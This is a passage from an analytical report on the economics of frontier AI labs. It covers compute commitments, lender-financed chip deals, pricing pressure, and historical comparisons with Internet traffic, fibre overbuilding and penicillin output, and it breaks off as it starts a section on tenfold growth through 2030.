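Once employees reach a dollar cap, a cheaper model lets them do more work, but the lab still receives $1,500 a month for each of them. Spending stays fixed as the price falls, much as it did among Ramp's customers in the autumn, so greater efficiency won't raise the labs' revenue from these customers until companies raise their caps. Uber's cap comes to $18,000 a year for each employee, well below the $122,000 a year that the median firm among Ramp's heaviest users was spending, so the cap might rise if the results were good enough.

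Rivals limit prices too. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, called Anthropic "extremely expensive" and said many people were urgently looking for alternatives. He said Microsoft aimed to reduce and eventually eliminate what it pays Anthropic. Microsoft has its own models to promote, but it was also one of Anthropic's largest customers, so his complaint has some credibility. Customers can switch to cheaper Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. American companies such as Fireworks run it on servers in the United States and keep none of the customer's data, which removes one of the main objections to using it.

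Heim expects prices to rise eventually if compute stays scarce, because that is how markets deal with shortages. But he said in the spring that companies preferred usage limits to higher prices, so that everybody could still use the product. A lab confident of its lead could charge much more during a shortage and serve only the customers who valued the work most. Anthropic instead cut its prices during the shortage, probably because it feared losing customers.

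Labs may earn more per chip by selling finished work rather than tokens. An insurer pays more for a completed underwriting decision than for the text that went into it, and PwC reports that Claude helped cut one underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. So far Anthropic charges little beyond the price of tokens. Its Managed Agents service, which runs an agent for the customer, adds 8 cents an hour, or about $700 a year for an agent that runs continuously.

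A lab that sells finished work also competes with the companies that buy its models to do the same work. According to Sacra, Forbes reported in November 2026 that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. The launch would raise Anthropic's revenue only if it earned more from lawyers directly than it lost from companies like Spellbook.

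## Who pays for the computing before the revenue arrives

Somebody has to pay for a chip before it earns anything. A data centre takes a year or two to build, so a lab has to decide in 2026 how much compute it will need in 2028. By then its revenue could be three times as high, or a hundred times as high if it keeps growing tenfold a year.

### The timing problem

Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that planning for 10x growth and getting 5x would bankrupt Anthropic. He was counting more than one year's bill, because compute contracts run for years. Ordering enough for $1 trillion of revenue in 2027 would have meant committing to pay $1 trillion a year for five years, when Anthropic's revenue run-rate was about $10 billion.

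His round numbers assume that half of compute spending goes to serving and that each dollar spent on serving brings in three dollars of revenue. On a smaller scale, a lab with $10 billion of revenue this year would need $33 billion of compute next year to grow fivefold and $67 billion to grow tenfold. The table shows what the lab would have left after paying for compute, before salaries and other costs.

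| Compute ordered now | Demand grows 5x | Demand grows 10x |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | $50 billion revenue, $17 billion left | $50 billion revenue, $17 billion left |
| $67 billion | $50 billion revenue, $17 billion short | $100 billion revenue, $33 billion left |

If the lab orders too much compute, it loses $17 billion, more than its revenue in the year it signed. If it orders too little, it still makes money, but it turns away $50 billion of sales unless it takes compute from research. Judged on next year's profit alone, the larger order is better only if the chance of tenfold growth is above two in three. Multi-year contracts raise that threshold because the lab has to pay every year. The threshold is lower if the lab fears that customers it turns away will stay with a rival.

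Amodei concluded that a lab makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 fit this fairly well. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter, when sales grew beyond the capacity it had ordered, and a loss in the third, when it bought expensive short-term compute to add capacity.

A lab's current revenue can't cover its costs while each model costs far more to train than the last. In another of Amodei's examples, a model that cost $1 billion to train last year brings in $4 billion this year and costs $1 billion to serve, for a profit of $2 billion. But the lab also spends $10 billion this year to train the next model, so it loses $7 billion overall. Investors and lenders have to supply the difference.

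### What the labs have promised to spend

Anthropic disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion through 2045 in its amended prospectus of 2 November, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. About $447 billion of that is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027. That leaves an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

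Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute, Dina reported. At that share, a compute bill of $116 billion a year would require about $200 billion in annual revenue, or 2.5 times October's run-rate. Revenue growing about 43% a year would reach that level by the middle of the period. Anthropic can order more, but its orders so far require far less than tenfold annual growth.

Other published totals count different things. MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion, for example, includes both fixed commitments and spending that may never happen, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* points out. An earlier draft of the prospectus, which put the total at $518 billion, gives the clearest account of what Anthropic can cancel. Reuters saw the draft, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* published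 the terms.

| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Runs until | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | 161.2 | | No, except in a default |
| Google | 111.1 | July 2033 | No, it pays for any shortfall in use |
| Amazon | 110.0 | April 2036 | No, it pays for any shortfall in use |
| xAI | up to 84.5 | 2029 | Largely, at 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | May 2033 | No, unless Microsoft breaks the contract |
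| AMD | over 20 | | Not stated |

The four contracts that Anthropic can't leave make up 80% of the total. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay the difference if its spending with Amazon falls below the minimum, so using fewer chips would save it nothing.

The xAI contracts, now with SpaceX, have since grown to as much as $120.5 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Because they can be ended at short notice, they are an insecure source of chips, but they would also be the easiest cost to cut if demand fell.

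Anthropic is in little danger of missing a payment soon. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit at the end of September, about twice what it owed over the following twelve months, and it raised more in November's share sale.

OpenAI's equivalent figure is a forecast, and much of it may never become a contract. In a July presentation, OpenAI expected to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In February it had given investors a target of about $600 billion, down from $1.4 trillion, as Futurism reported. Stan cautions that the July figure may cover more kinds of infrastructure than the February one.

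OpenAI expects $840 billion of revenue over the same five years, slightly less than the compute bill alone. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) adds that the company expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, which is nearly tenfold in four years, or about 1.8x a year. It still expects to burn $278 billion by 2030, and the $122 billion it raised in March would run out by 2028.

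Partners finance much of the rest. The cloud company Oracle is developing 4.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity for OpenAI, in addition to the first Stargate site in Abilene. It raised about $20 billion in November, half in shares and half in debt, and said this completed the funding for the contract, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*.

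### How lenders financed a gigawatt for Anthropic

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres, though its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt funding the plan. Investors arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so they were relying on growth that hadn't yet happened.

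The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. The lenders include several global banks, the investment firm Blackstone and funds managed by another investment firm, Apollo. They lend to a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, so the hardware they hold as collateral always roughly covers what they have lent.

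| Part of the debt | Amount, $ billion | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6.0 | US government bond yield plus 1 point | Yes |
| A2 | 24.0 | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and the B lenders get whatever remains. If the proceeds don't fully repay the A1 and A2 lenders, Broadcom covers the shortfall, up to $29 billion.

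Lenders charged 2.75 percentage points more for the B debt than for the A2 debt. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first.

The gap also gives a rough idea of how much lenders trusted Anthropic itself. If the B lenders would lose everything in a default, the extra interest would cover their expected losses at a default risk of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over the five-year lease. Their real estimate may have been lower, because lenders usually want to do better than break even, or higher, because they would hope to recover something from the chips. Either way, they thought Anthropic would probably pay but took the chance of failure seriously.

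Broadcom's support probably mattered more for the amount investors lent than for the interest rate. At 8.5% on the whole $34.5 billion, interest would have been about $0.8 billion a year higher, a twelfth of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter alone. Investors lent 13% of the total at that rate without Broadcom's support, but nobody knows whether they would have lent all of it on those terms.

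The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. At each site, a developer provides land, a power connection and permits. A project company borrows money to build the data centre, then leases it to the cloud company Fluidstack, which rents the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google absorbs part of the lenders' losses.

Lenders to one of these sites, Lake Mariner, receive 7.75% interest even with Google's support, two percentage points more than on the A2 chip debt. Epoch AI suggests that the higher rate reflects possible construction delays and the conditions attached to Google's promise. Delays are a greater risk for a data centre, which earns no rent until it is built, than for chips, which arrive as the lender pays for them.

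Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in frontier labs' compute. A lab doesn't have to raise the full cost itself if investors will lend against its future payments, and each deal that performs well should make the next one easier. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone designed their platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts of compute for frontier labs through 2028.

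A second deal, announced in October after Epoch AI's study, was almost twice as large. Banks and Blackstone agreed to lend $63 billion for more Broadcom chips, including about $43.5 billion of senior debt backed by Broadcom, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Broadcom promised that if Anthropic defaulted and the chips sold for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, it would pay the difference. For example, if $60 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion.

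The unsupported part of the October deal comes to about $19.5 billion, or 31% of the total, compared with 13% in the first deal. Lenders therefore seem to have become more willing to rely on Anthropic's own credit. But the companies didn't publish the interest rate on that part, which may have been high.

### What stands behind the guarantees

Across the two deals, Broadcom could owe lenders up to about $72 billion. If it backed the same share of a 20-gigawatt programme as it did of the first deal, it would guarantee more than $500 billion. The credit-rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that its risk would rise if it made several such deals in a short time.

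If Anthropic failed because demand for AI had collapsed, the collateral would also lose value, since other labs would have spare chips too. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA noted that TPUs are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use them. The same fall in demand would reduce Broadcom's own sales just as lenders called on its guarantees. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, argues that guarantees like these may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system.

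Anthropic's suppliers also lend to it directly. Under a March 2026 deal, it can pay part of its lease bill by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes carry 9% annual interest. If Anthropic misses revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at a 15% discount to the share price, so borrowing becomes more expensive when Anthropic is short of money. Google has offered up to $20 billion of financing and Amazon up to $15 billion.

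Some of Anthropic's suppliers are now also shareholders. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Micron and TSMC were among the buyers of $26 billion of its shares in November, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. If Anthropic's growth stopped, companies such as Broadcom would lose sales, the money they had lent and the value of their Anthropic shares at the same time.

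Borrowing has also become more expensive since Epoch AI published its study in August. Lenders to some data-centre projects raised the premium they charge over safe bonds by a median of 1.18 percentage points in three months, according to a Reuters analysis summarised by IRIB News (2026). The yield on unsecured debt from CoreWeave, the AI cloud company, reached about 17.5%. In October the annual cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default hit a record 3.25% of the sum insured.

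In a Federal Reserve survey that ended in late October, 87% of respondents named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, and complex AI financing was one of their main concerns, according to Asianet Newsable's *The $182B AI Financing Hangover* (2026).

High interest rates alone would not stop a lab whose sales were growing quickly. If a $50 billion site is funded with debt repaid evenly over five years, the average amount owed is about $25 billion. Paying 17.5% interest instead of 8.5% would add about $2.3 billion a year, raising the yearly cost of the site by roughly 18%. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to lend at all, but they have shown no sign of refusing the strongest borrowers. Investors also ordered several times as many Anthropic shares as the company had for sale.

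### How much more the industry would have to borrow

The hyperscalers used to pay for data centres mostly from their own profits. Goldman Sachs expects bonds to fund about 35% of their investment in 2027, according to the German market article *Unternehmensanleihen*. The bank expects them to borrow up to $420 billion that year, according to a companion article also titled *Unternehmensanleihen* (2026).

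Together, the two forecasts imply investment of about $1.2 trillion, or 1% of world output. The $780 billion not covered by borrowing would have to come mainly from the companies' own cash, which suggests that investment already takes most of their operating profit. The borrowing forecast may be too low, since Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had already sold more than $370 billion of bonds by early November 2026.

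Once profits grow more slowly than investment, borrowing has to grow faster than investment. The table starts from Goldman's figures for 2027 and shows what would happen if AI revenue grew tenfold in 2028, investment rose in step with the compute required, the hyperscalers' own cash grew 30%, and lenders provided the rest.

| Rise in revenue per compute dollar in 2028 | Investment needed, $ trillion | Borrowing needed, $ trillion | Growth in borrowing |
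|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 11.0 | 26x |
| 3.3x | 3.6 | 2.6 | 6x |
| 5x | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.3x |

If revenue per dollar spent on computing didn't rise at all, investment would take about 10% of world output, and the borrowing would exceed all that governments, banks and companies now raise by selling bonds. They sold $6.61 trillion of bonds between January and late October 2026, or about $8 trillion a year, according to JRJ's Chinese financial report *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026). If revenue per dollar rose 3.3-fold, the hyperscalers would still need to borrow about a third as much as that each year.

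Large cloud companies and data-centre developers sold about $368 billion of bonds in ten months of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier. That growth may be hard to repeat. They started from a low base because they had been paying for computing from profits, and their extra borrowing already made up about a third of the growth in the world's bond sales.

Repayment would be easy if revenue grew tenfold, since the combined revenue run-rate of Anthropic and OpenAI would rise from about $130 billion to $1.3 trillion in a year. But lenders would have to count on that growth before it happened. So far they have agreed to lend roughly $24 billion for Anthropic's chips without a supplier's guarantee.

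## How fast earlier companies and technologies grew

Lenders who finance chips for the AI labs are counting on growth that companies of this size have almost never achieved. You and Bye point out that technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue extremely rarely grow by over 100% a year. Based on earlier industries, they would expect the labs' growth to fall from 3x a year to 2x, then to 50%, and finally to the 20% to 30% of a mature technology giant. Instead, the labs' combined growth sped up from 2024 until the third quarter of 2026.

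### Companies that doubled after their first billion

In *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (October 2025), Epoch AI found four American companies that had grown from less than $1 billion of revenue to more than $10 billion in three years during the past fifty years: Google, Uber, the gas exporter Cheniere Energy and the vaccine maker Moderna. Only Google went on to reach $100 billion. Anthropic made the same jump in two years, from $0.4 billion in 2024 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

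Doubling revenue in a single year from above $10 billion is rarer still. Epoch AI found three companies that had done it: Nvidia (twice), the drug maker Gilead Sciences and Cheniere. It searched largely with chatbots and checked some of the results by hand, so it may have missed a few.

The table also includes Zoom and Moderna, which someone in the debate over Larsen's argument cited as counterexamples to the claim that Anthropic's growth was unprecedented. The figures for Zoom, Moderna and Nvidia's year to January 2026 are the companies' reported results.

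| Company | Fastest growth | Cause | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Doubled in one quarter of 2020, from $1.3 billion a year | Pandemic | Grew 7% in the year to January 2023 |
| Moderna | $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021 | Pandemic | $3.2 billion in 2024 |
| Gilead | $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014 | A hepatitis C drug | Levelled off, then fell within two years |
| Cheniere | $16 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2022 | A jump in gas prices | Levelled off, then fell within two years |
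| Nvidia | Slightly more than doubled two years running, from about $28 billion | AI chips | Grew 65% in the year to January 2026 |

Another participant replied that a pandemic had helped Zoom and Moderna, whereas Anthropic had simply improved its product. That makes Anthropic's growth more impressive, and perhaps more durable, since pandemics end. But Gilead also had a better product, and its revenue jumped only once, because patients cured by the drug didn't need to buy it again. Cheniere's jump came from high gas prices and reversed when they fell.

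Nvidia is the most encouraging example for the labs. The participant who raised Zoom and Moderna said that Nvidia had kept doubling every year after it reached a run-rate of $100 billion, which slightly overstates its 65% growth. But Nvidia is poor evidence about AI, because most of its growth comes from AI. Its customers buy the chips to train and serve models, so if their AI revenue fell short of expectations, Nvidia's growth would stop too.

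Growing from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue has usually taken most of a decade. Epoch AI found seven American companies that did it in ten years or less. Tesla and Meta took seven years, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon eight, Walmart nine and Google ten, and the median company grew about 1.3x a year. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took five. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, and it would pass $100 billion in 2027 if its run-rate that year averaged 23% above its October 2026 level.

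Epoch AI used these precedents to judge OpenAI's plan to reach $100 billion in revenue in 2028, and concluded that it would "probably not" succeed. A year later, OpenAI expects to reach that figure in 2027. This is a forecast, and OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November. But anyone relying on the precedents alone would have badly underestimated both labs in 2026.

In the investment firm ICONIQ's data on fast-growing software companies with revenue above $50 million, the growth rate fell by a third to a half each time revenue doubled. This is the nearest thing to a rule for companies growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annual pace of 4.7x, or 370%, in the third quarter. Under ICONIQ's rule, that rate would fall to 185–247% after one doubling and 93–164% after two, and revenue would rise 3x to 3.5x over the next year. Anthropic has already broken the rule once, when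 its annualised growth rose from 4.9x to 28x between one quarter and the next.

### Internet traffic

Growth in the total use of a technology is a fairer comparison for AI revenue as a whole than the growth of one company, because a company can grow by taking customers from a rival, as Anthropic partly did.

The best-known case of tenfold growth is Internet traffic in the mid-1990s. Until the end of 1994, most long-distance Internet traffic in the United States crossed a single network, the NSFNet backbone, which the government's National Science Foundation funded and measured closely. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), AT&T researchers Coffman and Odlyzko extended those measurements with their own estimates for the commercial networks that replaced the backbone. Their later paper, *Growth of the Internet* (2001), continued the series to 2000.

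| December | Traffic, terabytes a month | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 2.0x |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 2.2x |
| 1993 | 8.3 | 1.9x |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0x |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 9.6x a year for two years |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | about 2x |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | about 2x |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | about 2x |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | about 2x |

Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the burst to millions of people getting Internet access at home or at work at the same time as web browsers made it easy to use and web pages carried pictures, which take far more capacity than text.

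The paper says traffic grew by a factor of about 100 over those two years, or "about 1,000% per year". That is a small slip, since a hundredfold rise over two years is tenfold a year, an increase of 900%. More importantly, the 1994 figure is a measurement of one backbone and the 1996 figure is an estimate for all of them, which could overstate growth. Coffman and Odlyzko think that only a small fraction of traffic bypassed NSFNet in 1994, but if as much as a third did, the real growth was about 8x a year. Their 1996 estimates are also rough, since one method gives 1,800 terabytes a month in the middle of the year and their table gives 1,500 for December. None of this changes the main finding that traffic grew roughly tenfold a year for two years and doubled each year before and after that.

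The slowdown went almost unnoticed. People in the industry kept saying that traffic doubled every three or four months, which would be 8x to 16x a year. The US Commerce Department published a version of the claim in April 1998, using a source whose data ended in 1996. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* gives other examples. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. In 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that the doubling proved the country's supply of fibre could not meet demand within the next few years.

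Odlyzko shows that simple arithmetic was enough to refute this claim. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17 million-fold. Spread over 500 million users, the resulting traffic would have been 1.5 million bits a second for each user, day and night. Most people then had modems that could carry 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day. Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate of traffic at the end of 2000 is about one ten-thousandth of what the claim implies.

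Part of the confusion came from UUNet, which ran the largest backbone and was the source of the claim that traffic doubled every 100 days. Odlyzko (2010) wrote to a mailing list of network engineers that UUNet's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, and other people repeated the claim as a fact about all Internet traffic. AI forecasters can make the same mistake by generalising from Anthropic. Its revenue grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew threefold and then less than fivefold.

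### The fibre glut

Telecoms companies built for the faster growth figure. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* compares supply with demand on American long-distance networks between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Companies laid enough cable to increase the miles of fibre fivefold. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light down one strand, which raised the amount each strand could carry about 100-fold. Together these could have increased capacity 500-fold, while demand rose about fourfold.

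The fourfold figure follows from how fast each use of long-distance bandwidth was growing. At the end of 1997 the Internet used about 10% of the total and was doubling every year. Private company lines used 45% and grew 40% a year, and voice calls used the other 45% and grew 10%. Four years at those rates gives a total of 4.0 times the 1997 level. If the Internet's use had doubled every four months, total demand would have risen more than 400-fold. A 500-fold expansion would then have been about right, so the telecoms companies' plans were reasonable for the growth they believed in. *Growth in the "New Economy"*, a study of American bandwidth in the 1990s, found that the Internet was still too small a part of total bandwidth to affect the total's growth much.

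The glut followed a real shortage. In early 1998 customers waited close to a year for a fast leased line. By June 2001 only 5% of the fibre in the ground was in use, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) gave the same estimate seven months later and described a hair salon that had lost business while crews dug up its street 28 times. The salon still had no fibre connection, because companies had run out of money before linking their networks to customers. The compute shortage of 2026 is therefore weak evidence about demand in 2029, even if chipmakers have already sold that year's output.

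Traffic did not jump to fill new capacity on two academic networks that published enough data to test whether users had been waiting for it. In May 1998 the British network JANET doubled the capacity of its link to the United States. Its press release described brisk use of the new line as evidence of suppressed demand, but traffic rose by less than a third. The Swiss network SWITCH tripled its transatlantic link in December 1998, when the old one was so congested that it was losing data. Traffic spurted briefly and then returned to its usual growth rate, which averaged 88% a year over nearly five years.

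If AI customers behave like these users, a lab that ends its compute shortage should expect a modest one-off gain in sales. This is consistent with the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly than its compute spending.

The telecoms crash mainly hurt equipment makers and companies that had borrowed to build networks. Odlyzko found that revenue from telecoms services kept rising and Internet traffic kept doubling. AI suppliers and their lenders could therefore lose a lot of money even while AI use was growing quickly, if that growth was slower than the builders expected. Epoch AI makes a related point about OpenAI, that several earlier technology booms turned into busts simply because the value arrived later than investors needed it to.

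Some of the fibre was useful later, but less than people often suppose. Odlyzko (2023) wrote that, as far as he could tell, companies never used much of the fibre from around 2000, because better fibre came on the market. Some of them pulled the new fibre through empty pipes that builders had left in the ground. This was his impression, and he was asking other engineers for solid data. The AI equivalent of the empty pipes would be buildings and power connections, while the chips would lose most of their value within a few years.

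Coffman and Odlyzko saw reasonable arguments that Internet traffic would keep doubling each year until about 2010, but growth long ago fell below even that sceptical figure. Traffic through a large set of Internet exchange points, where networks pass data to one another, grew 23.4% in 2023 and 16.9% in 2024, according to *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025).

### Penicillin

American penicillin output grew faster than Internet traffic ever did. Companies made 21 billion units in 1943, 1,663 billion in 1944 and 6,800 billion in 1945, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. Output therefore rose 79-fold in one year and fourfold in the next. It then grew by an average of 2.1x a year to reach 133,229 billion units in 1949.

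Penicillin output started from a very small base in the year it grew 79-fold. In 1944 Time's *Science* section gave the dose for severe blood poisoning as a million units. At that dose, the 1943 output would have treated about 21,000 people. The 1949 output would have treated 133 million, close to the population of the United States, so demand could not have supported another thousandfold rise.

Much of the growth in penicillin output also came from improvements that companies could make only once. The early producers grew the mould in one-litre flasks with yields below 1%. By 1945 they were using 10,000-gallon tanks with yields of 80% to 90%. Yields could not rise 80-fold again, just as Anthropic's serving margin can't rise from 12% to 85% again. Other gains came from a more productive strain, which researchers found on a mouldy melon from a fruit market, and from corn-steep liquor, a by-product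 of maize processing that raised yields tenfold.

Penicillin had nearly every advantage that supporters of lasting tenfold growth expect for AI. The American government ran the wartime programme, chose 21 companies out of more than 175, and gave them priority for building materials. Demand was far ahead of supply in 1944 because, as Time reported, researchers were finding new uses for the drug faster than new ways to make it. Even so, growth slowed to fourfold in the second year. Penicillin is therefore a better example of how fast production can start than of how long tenfold growth can last. The later years are more encouraging, because output kept doubling for four years after the initial surge, which few products do.

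Penicillin sales in dollars grew much more slowly than output. The price fell from $20 per 100,000 units in 1943 to less than 10 cents in 1949. At those prices, the 1943 output was worth about $4 million and the 1949 output at most $133 million. Output rose more than 6,000-fold in six years, while its value rose about 32-fold, or 1.8x a year. The real figure could differ somewhat because not every buyer paid the quoted price, but the fall in price is well documented. USDA's *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics* reports that the price of a dose fell from $20 in July 1943 to 55 cents three years later.

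### Slower growth, and what customers paid

Most technologies never grew tenfold in a year after they reached the market. The table compares the two bursts with other communications technologies, using figures from Coffman and Odlyzko for modems and mobile phones and from Odlyzko for fibre. The mobile-phone series starts in 1985, so it leaves out the first customers.

| What grew in the United States | Fastest growth | When | Growth afterwards |
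|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin output | 79x | 1944 | 4.1x in 1945, then 2.1x a year to 1949 |
| Internet backbone traffic | 9.6x a year | 1995–96 | about 2x a year to 2000 |
| Mobile-phone subscribers | 2.5x | 1986 | 1.5x a year to 2000 |
| Mobile-phone revenue | 2.0x | 1986 | 1.4x a year to 2000 |
| Modems | 1.6x a year | 1965–70 | 1.25x to 1.3x a year in the 1970s |
| Long-distance fibre, in miles | 1.5x a year | 1998–2001 | Investment collapsed |

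Older networks grew more slowly still. Long-distance calls rose 12% a year between 1930 and 2000, and the number of voice circuits between the United States and Western Europe rose 16% a year between 1927 and 1995. The volume of American mail grew 5.6% a year for two centuries, a 50,000-fold increase overall.

Modems are a good example of why extrapolating early growth is risky. The United States had more than 150,000 of them in 1970, after five years of 60% annual growth. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if that rate had continued, Americans would have owned about 200 billion modems by the end of 2000. Forecasters at the time predicted growth of 25% to 30% a year, which is roughly what happened.

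The numbers of fibre miles and phones can grow only as fast as people can make and install them, and neither more than doubled each year for long. AI compute grew faster, tripling in 2025, but it counts the speed of chips as well as their number. It should therefore be compared with the total capacity of the fibre network, which grew 4.7x a year on Odlyzko's figures. Better technology can increase capacity much faster than builders can add physical units, but it did nothing to make customers use the extra fibre capacity.

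Customers' spending also grew more slowly than their use. American mobile-phone companies had 485 times as many subscribers in 2000 as in 1985 but only 140 times the revenue, because revenue per subscriber fell from about $1,760 a year to about $510. WorldCom, which owned UUNet, increased its sales of Internet connections to businesses by 56%, from $1.6 billion in 1999 to $2.5 billion in 2000, while traffic about doubled. In 1997 the fastest leased lines accounted for 41% of the bandwidth American companies rented but only 7% of the revenue.

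By the end of 2000, Internet backbones carried between 40% and 65% as much traffic as the long-distance voice network. American companies earned less than $25 billion from Internet access that year, while the whole telephone industry earned about $300 billion. Mobile phones generated less than a tenth of the Internet's traffic but about twice its revenue. Traffic was a very poor predictor of revenue in both cases. Token counts are a poor predictor of AI revenue for the same reason, and AI prices are falling much faster than phone or Internet prices did.

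### Why AI might be different

The best evidence against these comparisons is that Anthropic has already sustained tenfold growth for longer. Unless sales fall in the fourth quarter, its revenue will have grown roughly tenfold or more for three years in a row. Internet traffic did so for two years, and penicillin arguably for two. Anyone who had used these cases in late 2025 to predict an imminent slowdown would have been wrong. But some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI, and almost no further growth can come from that. For the comparisons to fail in 2027, the two companies' combined revenue would have to grow tenfold, which it last did in 2023, from a base of tens of millions of dollars.

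AI also changes faster than earlier products. A unit of penicillin did the same job in 1949 as in 1943, so its price could only fall. AI labs release a better model every few months and charge more for it, which is how Anthropic's revenue has kept rising while the price of older capabilities collapsed. But the Internet also kept gaining new uses, and its traffic still only doubled each year. Streaming audio was adding to traffic in 1998, and the file-sharing service Napster came soon after. Coffman and Odlyzko thought a succession of such spurts kept the doubling going. To sustain tenfold growth, AI's new uses would have to be much bigger relative to what came before. A second market the size of coding within a year of the first would be good evidence that they are, and customer support is so far the only candidate with much data.

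Customers can adopt AI without waiting for anyone to lay cable or build a phone network, so it could spread faster than telephones or fibre. Odlyzko was sceptical of the same argument about the Internet, finding that new products and services still took about a decade to reach most of their users, with the web browser as the notable exception. ChatGPT looks like another exception in its number of users, but spending on AI is further behind. The median firm on Ramp spends about a fiftieth as much on AI per employee as the median firm in the top 10%. If AI really spreads faster than earlier technologies, most of that gap should close within two or three years, and Ramp's monthly figures would show it early.

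AI could also have a much larger market than any of these technologies. The whole American telephone industry took in about $300 billion in 2000, while the world's knowledge workers earn more than $40 trillion a year. Epoch AI roughly estimated that the labs could take in $220 billion a year from current and near-term products. It assumed that about 20% of the world's $110 trillion output comes from tasks people could do remotely, that AI makes this work 10% more productive, and that the labs keep 10% of the gain.

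The generative AI industry's revenue was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026, according to an Exponential View newsletter figure cited by You and Bye. Epoch AI made its estimate for OpenAI alone and called the inputs speculative, so the industry hasn't necessarily hit a ceiling. But the estimate helps show what another tenfold year would take. Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined run-rate of about $131 billion in October. To reach $1.3 trillion from the same kinds of work, AI would have to raise productivity by about 25%, and the two labs would have to keep about 25% of the gain. Customers would probably notice a gain that large in their own accounts, and so far few report one. Keeping a quarter of it would be just as hard while rivals sell similar models, since one estimate puts the benefit to consumers at about ten times what they pay.

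AI may also help to increase its own supply. Penicillin could not be used to design better fermentation tanks, and the Internet did little to speed up the laying of fibre. If AI sped up chip design, factory construction or its own research enough, its supply could grow faster than any of the industries in the table. But the speed-up Amodei estimated inside Anthropic in early 2026 was still modest, and most of the delays in chips and power come from building sites, machine makers and permits. The first sign that AI had overcome these delays would be ASML or TSMC raising its output plans for 2028 by far more than the 30% steps it has announced so far.

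## What tenfold growth would require, year by year to 2030

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion equals an annual rate of about $68 billion. Tenfold growth each year would raise that rate to $680 billion in the third quarter of 2027, $6.8 trillion in the same quarter of 2028 and $68 trillion in 2029. The world produced $118 trillion of goods and services in 2025, and Anthropic's annual rate would pass that around November 2029.

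The table below works out what each of those years would need. It makes five assumptions:

- Anthropic's compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did up to 2025.
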